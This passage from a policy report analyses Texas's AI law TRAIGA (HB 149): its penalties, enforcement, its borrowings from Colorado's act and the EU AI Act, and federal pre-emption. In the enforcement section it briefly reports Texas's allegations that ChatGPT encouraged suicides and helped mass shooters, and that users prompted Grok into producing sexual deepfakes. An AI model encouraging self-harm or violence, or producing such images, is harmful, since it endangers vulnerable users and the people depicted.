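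The applicants would face two obstacles. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring these claims, though their rulings don't bind courts in Texas. And in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, so the applicants would probably need their own lawyer.

### The insurer's 5,000 denials

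To show how large the fines could be, Capriglione told IAPP that an insurer whose AI tool wrongfully denied home insurance to 5,000 people could be liable for each denial.

The law he wrote doesn't cover his example. TRAIGA exempts insurers from its discrimination section when they provide insurance services, if they are subject to the insurance laws against unfair discrimination or unfair practices. The exemption also covers the developers of their AI systems. None of the other bans applies to a wrongful denial of home insurance. Even without the exemption, a tool that turned people down by mistake would not meet the intent standard. The homeowners would have to rely on insurance law.

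A better example is a mortgage company that isn't a federally insured bank. Suppose it deliberately used AI to deny loans to 5,000 people because of their race and didn't fix the violation. The table shows how much the penalty depends on whether a court counts violations by program or by person. The middle column uses the 150 extra rejections from the hiring example, assuming the employer intended them.

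| | One violation | 150 applicants | 5,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curable | $10,000–$12,000 | $1.5–1.8 million | $50–60 million |
| Uncurable | $80,000–$200,000 | $12–30 million | $400 million–$1 billion |

Capriglione also told IAPP that he didn't want to punish companies acting in good faith, and that those that fixed a problem in time would avoid penalties. The largest fines are therefore likely only if a company refuses to change or a court decides the harm can't be undone.

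### Enforcement since January 2026

News coverage through early December 2026 appears to mention no lawsuits under TRAIGA, no count of complaints and no named sandbox participants. The law may still have had an effect, since the attorney general can investigate without announcing it, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days may never appear in court records.

Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, pursued technology companies under other laws. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) described an "aggressive campaign" that included a suit against Netflix in May. On 23 October Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters, according to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). The state asked for an order blocking minors from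 using ChatGPT and requiring an outside evaluator to approve new models.

These accusations resemble TRAIGA's ban on AI that encourages self-harm or violence. But Paxton sued under consumer protection laws, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported. Those laws were probably easier to use, since TRAIGA would have required the state to give OpenAI 60 days' notice and prove that the company intentionally aimed to encourage the harm. Paxton's choice supports both the industry argument that existing law already covers AI and the complaint that TRAIGA is weak.

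The suit also illustrates TCJL's worry about political discretion. Klibanoff noted that Altman competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Texas had taken no action against Musk over his chatbot, Grok, which users had prompted to make sexual deepfakes. The decision to sue OpenAI was Paxton's, as it would have been under TRAIGA, though this doesn't show that he sued for political reasons.

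### After the November election

Paxton lost his Senate race, and Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas, will replace him as attorney general in January 2027. Johnson named consumer protection and competition among his most urgent priorities in an interview published in The Gilmer Mirror as *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026). He is unlikely to be hostile to TRAIGA, since he and the other 30 state senators voted for it.

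In *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026), the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus says an attorney general has "enormous discretion" over which laws to enforce aggressively. Johnson could send more demands for information or bring the first TRAIGA case, but he would face the same intent standard and cure period as Paxton. He might decide that consumer protection law is easier to use.

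*Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that Governor Abbott also lost his re-election. His successor will fill three of the AI council's seven seats as terms expire, but the council can't make binding rules. Only the legislature, which meets again in January 2027, can let job applicants use the complaint page, allow private suits or replace the intent standard.

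## How far do the comparisons with Colorado and the European Union hold?

Critics of the 2024 versions often said that Texas was copying laws from elsewhere. In its December 2024 letter, the coalition objected to a "blue-state model". Dean Ball saw the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union rules spread to the rest of the world. Some journalists wrote that the first bill followed the EU's AI act, and others that it borrowed heavily from Colorado's. Capriglione, however, contrasted his approach with Colorado's.

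The critics were right about HB 1709, which repeats passages from both acts, sometimes with only a few words changed. HB 149, the enacted law, kept little of either act, so Capriglione's contrast fits it much better than the bill he first filed.

### How the two laws work

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), on 17 May 2024. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful "differential treatment or impact". The October draft of the Texas act used the same definition.

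The Colorado act required deployers to assess each high-risk system every year and to tell people before the system helped make a consequential decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The act did not ban any kind of AI system.

The EU act sorts AI by risk. Article 5 bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems, which the act mostly defines by listing their uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Before selling one, a company must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the act's requirements. Companies have few or no duties for most other systems, though they must normally tell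 users that a chatbot is a machine.

The Colorado and EU acts overlap, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) described Colorado's approach as risk-based, like the EU's. Readers can't tell from a shared feature alone which act Texas copied, but they can often tell from the wording.

### What Texas took from each

| Feature | Which act had it | HB 1709 | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Colorado | Yes | No |
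| Yearly impact assessment | Colorado | Yes | No |
| Risk management policy | Both | Yes | No |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Both | Yes | No |
| Notice that AI will help make a decision | Both | Only if the system interacts with the consumer | No |
| Correction of wrong data after a decision | Colorado | No | No |
| Appeal against a decision | Colorado | Yes, but not necessarily to a human | No |
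| Explanation of a decision | Both | Yes | No |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Both | High-risk systems | Government agencies and health care |
| Duties on distributors, and recalls | EU | Yes | No |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | EU | Yes | Only deliberate encouragement of self-harm, violence or crime |
| Ban on social scoring | EU | Yes, for everyone | Government bodies only |
| Ban on inferring traits such as race from biometric data | EU | Yes | No |
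| Limits on gathering online images to identify people | EU | Yes | Government bodies only |
| Check against the act's requirements before sale | EU | No | No |

HB 1709's duty of care for developers matches Colorado's almost word for word, including the phrase "intended and contracted uses". Its impact assessment has the same seven items as Colorado's, in the same order, plus an eighth on cybersecurity.

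The bans follow Article 5 of the EU act just as closely. HB 1709's clause on manipulation uses the same test of whether a technique has the "objective or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour. Its clause on biometric data repeats the EU's exception for labelling or filtering data that a company acquired lawfully.

HB 1709 therefore mostly took its high-risk duties from Colorado and its bans from Europe, but several of the duties are European too. The EU act requires companies to withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and HB 1709 has nearly the same requirement. Both treat a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system as if it had built the system. HB 1709's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision also comes from the EU act. These clauses support Ball's view more than the bans alone would, because they would have applied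 to ordinary business uses of AI.

In other ways, HB 1709 was narrower than Colorado's act. Its definition of discrimination left out the word "impact", and it covered only systems that weighed more heavily in a decision than any other factor. Colorado's act covered any AI output that assisted in a decision and could change it. HB 1709 exempted small businesses entirely, while Colorado excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments, the risk policy and a public statement about their systems, but not from the duty of care. Colorado also counted every resident as a consumer, so its act clearly protected job applicants.

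Some bans in the Texas drafts went further than the EU's. The October draft prohibited inferring emotions without consent in almost any setting, while the EU prohibits emotion inference only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. HB 1709's ban on systems capable of producing sexual deepfakes had no counterpart in the Colorado or EU act at the time.

### The fragments left in HB 149

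HB 149's ban on social scoring is closer to the EU's wording than HB 1709's was. HB 1709 would have banned scoring whether or not it harmed anyone. Like the EU's ban, HB 149's depends on whether the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. But the Texas ban covers only government bodies, while the EU's also applies to private companies. A landlord in Austin could therefore score tenants on their social media posts without violating the Texas ban.

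The enacted law defines an AI system in exactly the same words as Colorado's 2024 act. This is weak evidence of copying, since both definitions, like the EU's, resemble one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The clause barring private suits is stronger evidence, because it is nearly identical to Colorado's and has no such common source.

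The Texas Legislature's final text still presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but the chapter no longer requires reasonable care because the March 2025 rewrite removed that duty.

The Texas act also keeps a defence for companies that discover their own violations. Colorado's version was stricter because it also required a company to cure the violation and, in every case, to follow a recognised risk framework.

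### Colorado replaced its act before it began

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin. Lawmakers first moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. The act then drew a federal court challenge and criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act entirely.

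The Colorado House was much less divided over the replacement act than over the first. It passed the first act 41–22 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) and the replacement 57–6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of both.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares Colorado's old and new laws and shows that the new one no longer requires impact assessments or risk-management programmes. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must still notify consumers. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person affected can then correct factual errors and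 request meaningful human review.

Colorado also gives companies a 60-day cure period, as Texas does, but Colorado's ends in 2030 and applies only where a cure is possible. Its law creates no new private right of action.

These duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general is still writing the rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that the October draft went beyond the statute and that the state had not published a cost estimate. That month, EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

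### Europe delayed its high-risk rules and added bans

The EU has kept its act but postponed the most demanding part. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for standalone high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into products on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidance before they had to comply.

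The EU's bans, by contrast, have expanded. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and the amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Texas had banned some such systems 11 months earlier, but only those built with the "sole intent" of producing the material.

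### Did this prove the critics right?

Colorado's reversal supports the people who warned Texas against copying the Colorado act. HB 1709 would have taken effect on 1 September 2025, five months before Colorado's original start date. Texas companies would have been the first in the country to write these assessments, under a model that its Colorado sponsor voted to replace the following year. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, says Colorado's narrower replacement was meant to answer criticisms of the first act's scope, burden and uncertainty.

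But Colorado never tested the predictions that such a law would drive out investment or overwhelm small firms, because its 2024 act was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The repeal shows that lawmakers came to think the act required too much, or that they could not defend it politically, but it doesn't show what compliance would have cost. The EU's delay is even weaker evidence, because the high-risk rules remain law and the stated reason was that the standards weren't ready.

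Colorado's replacement law also counts against the claim that Texas had to choose between HB 1709 and almost no duties for business. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that Colorado shifted its focus from the technology to its results. Colorado dropped the assessments, so "refines" understates the change, but the state kept the parts of the law that a rejected applicant would notice.

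In the example of the Houston employer, a program rejects older applicants without anyone intending it. From January, an applicant rejected by the same program in Denver should learn that the employer used it and what part it played, and could ask a person to reconsider. TRAIGA gives the Houston applicant none of these rights.

### Should states make their own AI laws?

NetChoice objected that separate state laws would subject companies that operate nationwide to conflicting rules. Some evidence supports this. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan describes their thresholds as "vastly different" from Colorado's. A national employer will have to work out which of its hiring tools each state's rules cover.

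HB 149 adds little compliance work because it doesn't require most private companies to send notices or write assessments. A company that isn't trying to discriminate or cause harm can usually run the same system in Texas as elsewhere. The objection that state laws create a patchwork of rules was much stronger against HB 1709, which would have added a third test for deciding which uses of AI are important enough to regulate. Texas lawmakers accepted a version of this argument when they barred cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

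When Governor Abbott signed HB 149, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which explains the caution about federal law in his signing message. Nine days later, on 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

In January 2026, several of the groups behind the coalition letter signed another supporting federal pre-emption. This is consistent with their complaint about compliance costs but harder to reconcile with their earlier advice that Texas should copy Utah, because a broad federal override could also stop states from doing that.

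Supporters of state authority argue that Congress has passed no general AI law, so blocking state laws would leave people without protection until it does. They also argue that states can learn from each other's mistakes. Colorado and Texas are a fair example, since both dropped impact assessments before any company had to write one under their laws. But a business that prepared for the Colorado act still spent money on rules that never took effect.

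President Trump sided with the opponents of state regulation. In December 2025 he ordered a crackdown on state AI laws, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). He directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order couldn't repeal a state law by itself, and by June 2026 states were increasingly passing such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

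The administration has been most hostile to the kind of rule that Texas abandoned. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though Colorado had already repealed it. HB 149 is a less obvious target because of its intent standard.

Congress could limit HB 149 more than the president can. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of HB 149's bans cover both developing and deploying an AI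 system. Under the federal draft's wording, Texas might lose the power to sue a developer but could probably still sue an employer that used AI to discriminate on purpose.

A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But it would give AI companies a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, so groups that want pre-emption to reduce regulation might not like it. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, and HB 149 remains in force.
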